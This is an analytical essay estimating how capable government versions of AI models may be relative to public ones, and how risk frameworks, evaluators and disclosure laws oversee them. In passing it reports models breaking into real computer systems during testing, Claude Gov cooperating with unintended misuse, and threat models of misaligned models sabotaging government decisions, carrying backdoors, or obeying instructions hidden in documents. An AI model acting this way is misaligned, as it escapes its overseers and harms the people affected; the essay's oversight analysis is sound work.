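AI has since made related attacks cheaper. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports using Claude in September 2026 to factor an 896-bit number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to give it. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A GPU is the type of chip that also trains AI models. By the formula that Adrian and colleagues used, a 1,024-bit number would need about 30 times as much work, or 900 GPU-years, which would cost roughly $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This is only a loose comparison, because factoring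 is several times easier than the calculation Adrian and colleagues studied. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported two more ways to cut the cost of attacking 1,024-bit keys.

### When the secret is an idea

Counting spending and hardware does not reveal a secret method. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government adopted in 1977. Its designers found that an attacker could learn about the key by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and comparing the results. They strengthened the cipher against this technique, now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew about the technique, and IBM kept it secret at the agency's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed the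 story in 1994.

Any outsider who estimated the NSA's abilities in 1980 from public algorithms and computer prices would have missed a whole class of attacks. Their upper bound would therefore have been too low, even if they had carefully counted the agency's computers.

Similar secrets may exist now. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work for OpenAI, has said that leading AI companies may hold undisclosed cryptography results, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026). A supplier could also have an unpublished training method that makes a government version much better than outsiders expect. But it would probably not reserve that method for government customers, because a better public model earns more money. Any resulting gap is therefore unlikely to last close to the 16 years or so that differential cryptanalysis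 stayed secret. The estimate below assumes that the supplier uses methods similar to those in public research, so the true figure could be above its high result.

### The public model's time horizon

The estimate is for a hypothetical government version on the day an agency starts using it, in late 2026. It starts from *H*, the time horizon of the best public model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model with a 27-hour time horizon would succeed about half the time on a task that takes a skilled person 27 hours. The paper also reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

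METR gets these figures by paying skilled people to do the tasks and fitting a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time people needed. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons across all economically valuable work probably range over several orders of magnitude. The 27-hour figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for an agency's software work, but not for its work on intercepted phone calls.

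Which public model is best depends on the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on that index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software tests alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. An agency that had only GPT-6 Astra would have had a model slightly ahead of other public models overall but slightly behind Fable in software.

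### Adding a lead or a lag

An agency may be using a model that is older or newer than the best public one. If progress stays steady, the government version's time horizon is:

*G* = *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*)

- *G* is the time horizon of the government version.
- *m* is its lead over the best public model in months of progress, with a minus sign for a lag.
- *d* is the doubling time, 3.6 months.

The low case assumes a lag equal to the 203 days between OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Mil and its launch. If OpenAI had supplied the best model available in February and never updated it, soldiers would have started with a model 6.7 months behind. The formula then divides *H* by 2^(6.7/3.6), or about 3.6, which reduces it from 27 hours to 7.4. The dates are on record, but the lag is an assumption because outsiders don't know which model OpenAI installed.

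The high case assumes a lead of three months, roughly how long the NSA had Claude Mythos Preview before the public could download a model that completed the same simulated attack. A lead that long multiplies *H* by about 1.8, giving 48 hours.

A more recent case confirms that better models can exist for weeks before the public learns much about them. METR (2026) had tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23 and judged it "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR published that finding 47 days later, on November 9. It had access for evaluation, and nothing in its account indicates that an intelligence agency also had the model.

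The agency's lead in capability may also be smaller than its lead in calendar time. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, compared two unreleased Anthropic models with public ones of the same date on a METR graph and found them ahead by only about three weeks' progress. If the agency's lead were that short, the high result would fall from 48 hours to 31. But this is one reader's interpretation of a graph, and METR could not share most of the underlying data, so it is too weak a reason to lower the upper bound.

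The central case assumes a two-month lag, near the midpoint between the two extremes. Security approval usually delays a model, and only a few agencies have had early access so far.

### What the contract money could buy

The sums in the contracts give a rough idea of how much training the government itself could have paid for. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in AI training. Suppose that it costs $2 per hour to rent and that training uses 40% of its peak speed. Both figures are assumptions. Two million dollars then buys:

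1. $2,000,000 ÷ $2 = 1 million chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10⁹ seconds
2. 3.6 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations

The result would halve at $4 per hour and double at $1. It depends far more on whether the estimate uses the $200 million ceiling or the roughly $2 million the Pentagon first committed to each supplier in 2025, a choice that changes the result by a factor of 100.

Leading companies do not publish the size of their training runs, so the table uses an assumed size of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about what Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 in 2025. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger, which would make every percentage smaller.

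| Money spent on computing | Operations | Share of a leading training run |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, the initial commitment | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| $70 million | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| $200 million, the ceiling | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 28% |

Two million dollars would have paid for more than four times the computing used to train GPT-3, but it is a tiny fraction of the cost of a current leading training run. It is still enough for ordinary fine-tuning, which usually costs under 1% of the original training. Further training on the scale of Google's Minerva, which used about 10% as much computing as the original training, would cost roughly $70 million, almost nine times what the Pentagon initially committed to its four 2025 suppliers combined.

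Not all of the money goes to computing. The contracts that The Intercept obtained also cover briefings and staff training, and according to one document, Google leads several seminars on the responsible use of AI. A supplier that spent half of its $2 million on such work would have enough left for only 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations of model training.

These limits don't hold if the company pays for the training itself. Adrian and colleagues could use the US codebreaking budget as a limit because the NSA would presumably have had to buy its own hardware. An AI company can train a government version at its own expense, as Anthropic says it did with Claude Gov. It may also own its chips or rent them in bulk, which could bring its costs well below $2 per hour. The contract money therefore limits only what the government has funded, not how capable the model is.

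The table is useful for checking whether an assumed training gain was affordable, but the money is not another multiplier in the formula. Computing power improves a model only through training, so counting both the purchase of computing and the gain from training would count the same improvement twice.

### A gain in one field

Experiments usually report the gain from specialised training as a change in a test score, which has to become a change in time horizon before it can enter the estimate. METR's curve makes this possible. The odds of success are 1 at a success rate of 50% and 4 at 80%. Assume that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon. Training that multiplied the odds by 4 at every task length would then make the horizon five times as long. More generally, if training multiplies the odds by *k*, it multiplies the horizon by:

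*n* = *k*^1.16

The exponent is log 5 / log 4. Applied to results from earlier experiments, the formula gives these values:

| Case | Success rate before and after | *k* | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking training for gpt-oss | No significant change | About 1 | About 1 |
| Biology training for gpt-oss, long answers | 66.9% to 71.5% | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics training for a Qwen model, tested on the BoxNet planning task | 3.8% to 9.9% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
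| Invented example | 30% to 76% | 7.4 | 10 |

The conversion treats the biology scores as success rates, although they come from graded written answers. The invented example is a rise of 46 percentage points, which is large but within the range of 32 to 66 points that Baseten measured on three customer tasks.

The low case assumes no gain, as in the hacking experiment. The central case assumes a factor of 2, more than OpenAI achieved in biology, because a military task may be less familiar to the public model. The high case assumes a factor of 10, which equals a year of general progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The initial $2 million would cover fine-tuning of the kind that produced the gains in the table. A factor of 10 might cost much more, particularly if the training had to teach the model new material.

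These factors apply only to the field in which the supplier trained the model, so they should multiply the public model's horizon in that field. Nobody has measured that horizon for most intelligence work, so the result is a ratio. If the public model can handle ten-minute tasks in a rare dialect and the ratio is 2, the government version can handle tasks of about 20 minutes. Doubling the 27 hours from METR's software tasks to 54 would be meaningless, because those tasks are from a different field.

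Specialised training can also reduce general ability. Baseten measured a drop from 0.78 to 0.73 in following instructions, which the same conversion turns into a time horizon about 0.7 times as long. The low case applies this factor, *a*, to general ability, and the other two cases include no loss.

### Low, central and high results

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public time horizon, *H* | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours | Measured |
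| Doubling time, *d* | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | Measured |
| Lead or lag, *m* | −6.7 months | −2 months | +3 months | Assumed, with the low and high values taken from reported dates |
| Effect of adaptation on general ability, *a* | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | Assumed, with the low value taken from one measurement |
| Gain in the specialist field, *n* | 1 | 2 | 10 | Assumed, guided by measurements on other models |

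The general time horizon is *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*) × *a*. In the specialist field, the ratio to the best public model is 2^(*m*/*d*) × *n*.

| Result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| General time horizon | 5.2 hours | 18 hours | 48 hours |
| Ratio to the best public model, in general | 0.19 | 0.68 | 1.8 |
| Ratio to the best public model, in the specialist field | 0.28 | 1.4 | 18 |

In the central case, the government version is worse than the best public model at general work and somewhat better in its speciality. Its capability gap is about −9 hours on tasks like METR's. But the ranges for both kinds of work include 1, so the evidence does not establish which model is better at either.

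The estimate leaves out the gain from making many attempts at each task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks near its time horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A perfect checker that picked out any success could therefore raise the success rate from about 50% to about 67%. That doubles the odds of success and makes the time horizon about 2.2 times as long. A private customer could do the same, so this would not widen the capability gap.

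### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | General time horizon | Ratio in the specialist field |
|---|---|---|
| Lead or lag, from −6.7 to +3 months | 7.4 to 48 hours | 0.55 to 3.6 |
| Specialist gain, from 1 to 10 | No change | 0.68 to 6.8 |
| Effect of adaptation, from 0.7 to 1 | 13 to 18 hours | No change |
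| Doubling time, 10% shorter or longer | 18 to 19 hours | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Public time horizon, wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 8 to 42 hours | No change |

The lead or lag matters most for general ability, and the training gain matters most in the specialist field. The doubling time *d* hardly matters here because a lag of two months is shorter than one doubling time. It would matter more for an older model. A model 12 months behind would have a time horizon of 2.7 hours if *d* is 3.6 months, but 8.2 hours if *d* is 7 months.

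The ranges for the last two rows come from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were much less certain, because an error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

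METR's own revisions have also been large. When METR (2026) moved to a bigger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

An error in *H* scales the estimates for the government and public versions by the same factor, so the ratios are more reliable than the hours. Such errors therefore matter much less when comparing the two versions than when judging whether an agency's model can complete a two-day task.

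The hours may also exaggerate how much ordinary work either model can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons derived from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact factors are uncertain because Naam used extrapolated horizons rather than direct METR measurements, but an overestimate is plausible because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own tasks.

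If real work reduces both models' time horizons by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio may change on a government system, because missing tools could put a government version below the estimate and connecting it to an agency's own databases could put it above.

### Why the factors may not multiply

The formula for the specialist field treats a lead in time and a gain from training as independent, but a version with the largest possible training gain probably has less chance of being three months ahead. Preparing data, training a model and getting the result approved take time, during which public models improve. If this work took four months longer than a plain installation, a three-month lead would become a one-month lag, and the high ratio would fall from 18 to 8.

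The gain also depends on the model. A newer general model may already do well at the task, as Baseten's models did on its leasing test, in which case specialised training adds little. An analyst who multiplies a gain measured on an old open-weight model by the lead of a new closed one will probably overestimate the result.

The same multiple can also be easier to achieve at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of 10. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, which gives some support to the formula for general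 time horizons measured in hours. But if the public model can handle only three-minute tasks in some field, a modest amount of training might produce a factor of 10 or more, and an analyst should not apply the same factor to work that takes all day. Fithian studied mainly software tasks, so the range of similar difficulty may be different for intelligence work.

The low and high results are not the ends of a probability range. The high ratio of 18 requires both early access and a large training gain in the same model. If each had a 10% chance and the two were independent, both would occur 1% of the time. They also conflict, which makes the combination even less likely. The high ratio is useful for preparing for a bad case but would be a poor guess at what a typical agency has.

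### Facts that would narrow the range

Knowing the model's name and when the agency received it would narrow the estimate of general ability the most. The high estimate is now about nine times the low one, but if an outsider learned that the model was exactly two months behind the best public one, the range would shrink to between 13 and 18 hours. This information may not be secret, because a product notice or a user of the unclassified GenAI.mil portal could reveal which version of ChatGPT the portal runs.

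For the specialist field, the most useful data would be the scores of the public base model and the government version on the same test, with refusals counted separately. If the scores were 60% and 70%, training would have multiplied the odds of success by about 1.6 and the time horizon by about 1.7, which would replace an assumed range of 1 to 10. The agency could publish the two scores without releasing the questions, but it might still object to revealing how good its model is.

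Outsiders could reduce the uncertainty about the same input themselves by fine-tuning a strong open-weight model on unclassified material, such as recordings of a rare dialect from consenting speakers. A complete record of contract spending would help much less, because the smallest sum on record is already enough to pay for ordinary fine-tuning, and the supplier may have paid for anything larger.

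## What an unknown gap does to risk assessment and public oversight

AI companies test what a model can do to decide how carefully to guard it. In the worked estimate, a government version's general time horizon could be anywhere from a fifth to almost twice that of the best public model. Precautions chosen for the public model may therefore be too weak or needlessly strict for the government version.

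### How a version can cross a threshold unseen

The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie precautions to test results. Anthropic's framework has two levels of protection in use. ASL-2 is the basic level, and ASL-3 adds stronger defences against model theft and filters that check requests and answers in real time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes one of the tests behind ASL-3. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, and those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Anthropic had set the threshold at 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70%.

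Opus 4 fell 7 points short, within the 13-point margin of error. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections anyway because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

Under Anthropic's rules, a modified model keeps the safety level of the model it came from. Suppose a supplier fine-tuned Sonnet 4 for an agency that defends against biological attacks, and the training raised its score from 42% to 72%. The new version would exceed the threshold but stay at ASL-2 unless someone repeated the trial. That might not happen, since Anthropic did not repeat the trial even for Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. A rise of 30 points is unlikely, given that OpenAI's biology training raised gpt-oss's score by less than 5 points on each of its main tests, but a base model that started at 66% would need only 4 more points to reach the threshold.

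A government version could cross the threshold in this way through changes that add ability, such as specialised training, secret data or better tools. Fewer refusals alone could not have this effect. Anthropic tests for dangerous abilities on a variant it has trained to refuse less, so the results already apply to a government version that differs only in its refusals.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude Gov

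Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 report that the main Claude Gov version was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, "lightly fine-tuned" to refuse less in classified settings. The 2025 announcement and the court papers did not name the base model. Four newer Claude models, including Opus 4.6, were already public by the time of the report, so Claude Gov was probably less capable than the best public Claude model at general work.

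In an appendix to its report, Anthropic describes Claude Gov's capabilities as "presumably similar" to those of its base models. That is a reasonable guess if the changes were light, since removing refusals from gpt-oss left its general ability intact. But Anthropic's report contains no capability test of Claude Gov.

Anthropic tested Claude Gov's behaviour in simulated conversations, with another AI model playing the user. Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, including some for which Anthropic had not meant to reduce refusals. The company found little or no change in deception or sabotage. It redacted some details to protect its intellectual property. The appendix lists the alignment of other Claude Gov versions (how far they behave as their developers intend) as unknown.

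Anthropic's 2025 claim of equally rigorous safety testing was about earlier versions, and the company may have run further tests on the later one that it did not report. But the published assessment is much thinner than the one for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic calls it lightweight.

Claude Gov inherits ASL-3 from Sonnet 4.5, but some of the protections can't work the same way, because Anthropic does not see how agencies use the model and Claude Gov's monitoring system can't block requests. Access controls partly make up for this, because every user needs at least a Secret clearance and has to work on an accredited network. These controls should keep out an outsider such as a terrorist, but offer less protection against a malicious insider or misuse by the agency itself.

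Anthropic also considered whether a misaligned Claude model might sabotage decisions inside a government. It judged this unlikely, partly because it expected governments to adopt AI cautiously. It conceded that its limited view of government use made it harder to test for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an adversary could plant in a model and trigger later.

Anthropic listed findings that would call its risk assessment into doubt, including credible evidence that a major government relied on a language model enough for it to heavily influence high-stakes decisions. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive whether the military had used the company's tools in one particular strike, he said he did not know. Using Claude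 to identify targets does not prove heavy reliance, but a company that does not know how the military uses its tools may have to learn from the press whether its risk assessment still holds.

Risk reports can cover unreleased models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) centres on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The company uses Model 2 heavily for its own work and does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates that Model 2's lead of 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index equals about a month of progress, though he suspects the index understates the lead. No public evidence shows that an agency has Model 2, but an upper bound should allow for models like it.

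### OpenAI's and Google's frameworks

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how the company deploys a model makes the previous assessment inapplicable. Moving a model to a classified network and loosening its refusals could count as such a change, but OpenAI itself decides whether it does. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties precautions to "critical capability levels" and also covers large deployments inside the company. Neither edition has separate rules for government versions of models.

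OpenAI has given assurances about the safeguards on the Pentagon's model, but its posts about ChatGPT Mil and the classified agreement contained no test results. Anthropic's short assessment of Claude Gov therefore appears to be the most specific that any of the three companies has published.

### How large a safety buffer would have to be

A company can allow for later improvements by taking precautions before a model reaches the dangerous level, leaving a margin that Davidson and colleagues called a safety buffer. The company estimates how much post-training could improve the model after testing, then acts as if the model had already improved that much.

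The size of the buffer follows from the compute-equivalent gain. If ten times more training compute raises a test score by *s* points, and later post-training could have a gain of *g*, the buffer is:

buffer = *s* × log₁₀ *g*

The bioweapons trial, for example, had a threshold of 70%. Anthropic has not published a figure for *s*, so we assume it is 20 points.

| Largest expected gain, *g* | Buffer | Score at which precautions begin | Opus 4, at 63% | Sonnet 4, at 42% |
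|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 64% | Below | Below |
| 5 | 14 points | 56% | Above | Below |
| 30 | 30 points | 40% | Above | Above |

With a gain of 5, the buffer puts Opus 4 at ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, the same levels Anthropic chose by judgement. With a gain of 30, Sonnet 4 would also need ASL-3 protection.

The right value of *g* depends on who might improve the model. An ordinary customer can add tools and write better prompts. A supplier working for an agency has the model's parameters, its own best training methods and perhaps secret data, so the government version may need a wider buffer than the public release.

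With a very wide buffer, a company would treat almost every model as dangerous. Testing each government version before delivery would allow a much smaller buffer. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, combined the two approaches. The company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, using early warning tests that left a buffer for progress between rounds.

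### What reviewers learned from unpublished evidence

METR reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic supported this claim partly with a survey of 16 staff, and reported that none of them believed the model could soon replace a junior researcher. METR found the sample too small and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

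METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A government version generates little such evidence. If public Claude were far more capable than Anthropic believed, customers would soon write about it, but someone who discovered the same thing on a classified network could not.

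The August report described the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that this was correct. They attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and considered the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment.

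The three reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied on the internal version alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

One case can't show how often public evidence makes a company look better than it should, but there is a reason to expect it. Examples of failed monitoring embarrass the developer and help attackers, and the developer can cite the risk of helping attackers as grounds for leaving them out. Outsiders should therefore treat the published account of a model's safeguards as closer to the best case than to a neutral estimate.

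The reviewers' reasoning is also hard to apply to government versions. The argument that a model is safe mainly because it can't do much weakens when nobody outside knows what the model can do. That argument still worked for Claude Gov in February 2026, when its base model was weaker than Opus 4.6, but it would not work for a version built on an unreleased model.

Even reviewers with extensive access can struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

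### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have this access.

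Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

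| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Announced length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use | Four months, with six people |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | None given |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | None given |

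*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use". METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had a similar focus. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents that the developers used internally. None of these assessments focuses on a model running at an agency.

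Anthropic's promise is broader, because it could cover testing Claude Gov before delivery, but Amodei did not mention government versions in the pledge. An evaluator inside the company could at least compare Claude Gov with its base model on unclassified tasks to check the claim that they are "presumably similar". On a classified network, the evaluator would face the same clearance and publication rules as any other outsider.

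The agreements also limit what evaluators can publish about ordinary models. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under. A similar right would be valuable for government versions because it would let evaluators disclose that they had not seen one.

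Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has nevertheless published conclusions that the companies hosting it can't have welcomed. The lack of authority matters more for government versions, because the company may not be free to grant access to them even if it wants to.

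### Disclosure laws and their exemptions

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers the public base model if the company offers it in Europe, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to test them and report serious incidents. These duties give outsiders more information about the base model, but not about what the supplier changed for a military customer. A version that only US agencies use is also outside the European market.

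California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A government version might require a report, since the law counts making a model available to a third party as deployment. But the law does not define how large a modification has to be, and Anthropic could argue that light fine-tuning is not substantial.

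SB 53 has further gaps for government work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, developers may redact information to protect national security, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Congress could also override it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would have displaced much state AI law.

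Civilian US agencies have to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, but the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on federal AI exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The public could learn from an inventory that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses Claude, but not whether the NSA does. Even a complete entry describes a use, such as summarising documents, and need not include the model's version or test scores.

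The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies' records, so a requester can't use it to obtain test results that only a company holds. Agencies can also withhold classified information and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made business information easier to withhold. It ruled that if a company keeps information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, the company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

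The fully redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 contract amendment shows the effect on public oversight. The law requires agencies to release any part that they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so the government was in effect asserting that no useful sentence could be released on its own. Readers can tell from the heading that the contract deals with oversight, but not whether OpenAI supervises the Pentagon's use, the Pentagon supervises OpenAI's engineers, or the section just sets out who keeps the logs.

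OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The redacted section may explain how those limits are enforced, but readers can't check. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. That is weak evidence that the companies differ, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

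In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a common way of assessing AI models. The team could measure the capability gap by running the same tests on a government version and a public model, but outsiders would see the results only if the Pentagon or Congress released them.

### Whether secret checks are enough

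Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute sees a conflict of interest in the companies' risk forecasts for the Pentagon. She told The Intercept that the forecasts they have produced so far contain little evidence and favour speculative dangers that suit their interests. She called company self-assessment of life-or-death risks a "subversion of democratic processes". The Brennan Center, a legal institute, has argued that national security exemptions leave some of the AI uses most dangerous to civil liberties under the weakest rules.

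Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, gives the fullest version of this argument in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. Even the officials who use an AI system may not understand how it reaches its results, and secrecy hides both the system and the officials from the public. Congress and the courts already struggle to supervise secret programmes, and AI makes this harder because the officials they question may be unable to give a good explanation.

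Defenders of secrecy reply that an enemy can learn a great deal from small facts. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), allowing the agency to withhold the names of researchers and institutions because a foreign service might combine harmless-looking details into something valuable. An adversary could, for example, use a translation test score to work out which dialect is safest to speak on the phone, or a list of failed cyber tasks to work out which defences work.

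On this view, accountability doesn't require publication. Cleared testers can measure the model, inspectors general can investigate the agency, and congressional committees can read the results and withhold money. President Obama's 2009 executive order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

METR's October review supports part of each argument. People with access to withheld material learned something important that the public could not, as defenders expect cleared testers to do. But the public knows about the disagreement only because METR could publish it. A cleared tester who reached the same view of Claude Gov might be allowed to report it only to the agency that wanted to use the model.

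Official overseers have also had mixed success. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. That month he also removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum. The inspector general's office and the board still have the legal power to see secret material, but an official who fears dismissal has less reason to use that power against the administration.

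Congress has had trouble getting complete answers even about unclassified matters. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during testing. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions the company had not fully answered, including which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs had covered and whether there had been other incidents. Committees with access to classified briefings can ask more, but their members also have to understand what they hear. Senator Warner may not have understood what the NSA's director told him about Mythos.

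AISI has published success rates for general commercial models on simulated networks, which weakens the strongest claim for secrecy, that governments can't safely publish capability results. But publishing how a model performs on real intelligence tasks would reveal much more.

### Publishing the base model but no scores

One possible compromise is for an agency or its supplier to disclose which base model was used, the installation date and the broad types of changes made, but no test scores. Each of these details would help outsiders and adversaries in different ways.

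| Item | What outsiders could do | What an adversary could do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Test it directly, with refusals counted separately | Rehearse attacks on a public copy |
| Installation date | Work out how far the agency lags behind public models | Look for periods when the system is out of date |
| Classes of change | Decide whether to allow for a gain in ability or only for fewer refusals | Guess at the agency's priorities, if the classes are narrow |

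Anthropic has already made most of this disclosure for one model. Its February report named Sonnet 4.5, the secure clouds that host Claude Gov and the purpose of the fine-tuning, but not when each agency installed the model. An outsider can therefore measure the general ability of Sonnet 4.5 instead of guessing which Claude model to start from. If reducing refusals really was the only change, the outsider can also leave out the tenfold specialist gain in the high case of the worked estimate.

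Naming the base model carries a real risk because attacks that work on one version of a model often work on a close relative. An adversary could practise on public Sonnet 4.5 and then hide the successful instructions in documents that an agency's model might read. But official confirmation would only save the adversary some work, since it can already guess the base model from a short list of candidates. Delaying disclosure by six months would further reduce the benefit to the adversary, but outsiders would then be learning about a model that the agency may already have replaced.

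Disclosing only broad classes of change would protect the agency's priorities better than disclosing detailed ones. An agency would reveal much less by reporting "further training on classified text" than by naming a dialect, and analysts would still learn that tests of the public model may not be enough.

However, the compromise would leave out important findings about unintended behavior. Anthropic's most worrying result was that Claude Gov cooperated with misuse in ways the company had not intended. A notice that listed only "fewer refusals" as a type of change would not have revealed this. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the notice was accurate, or whether the supplier had made changes it didn't disclose.

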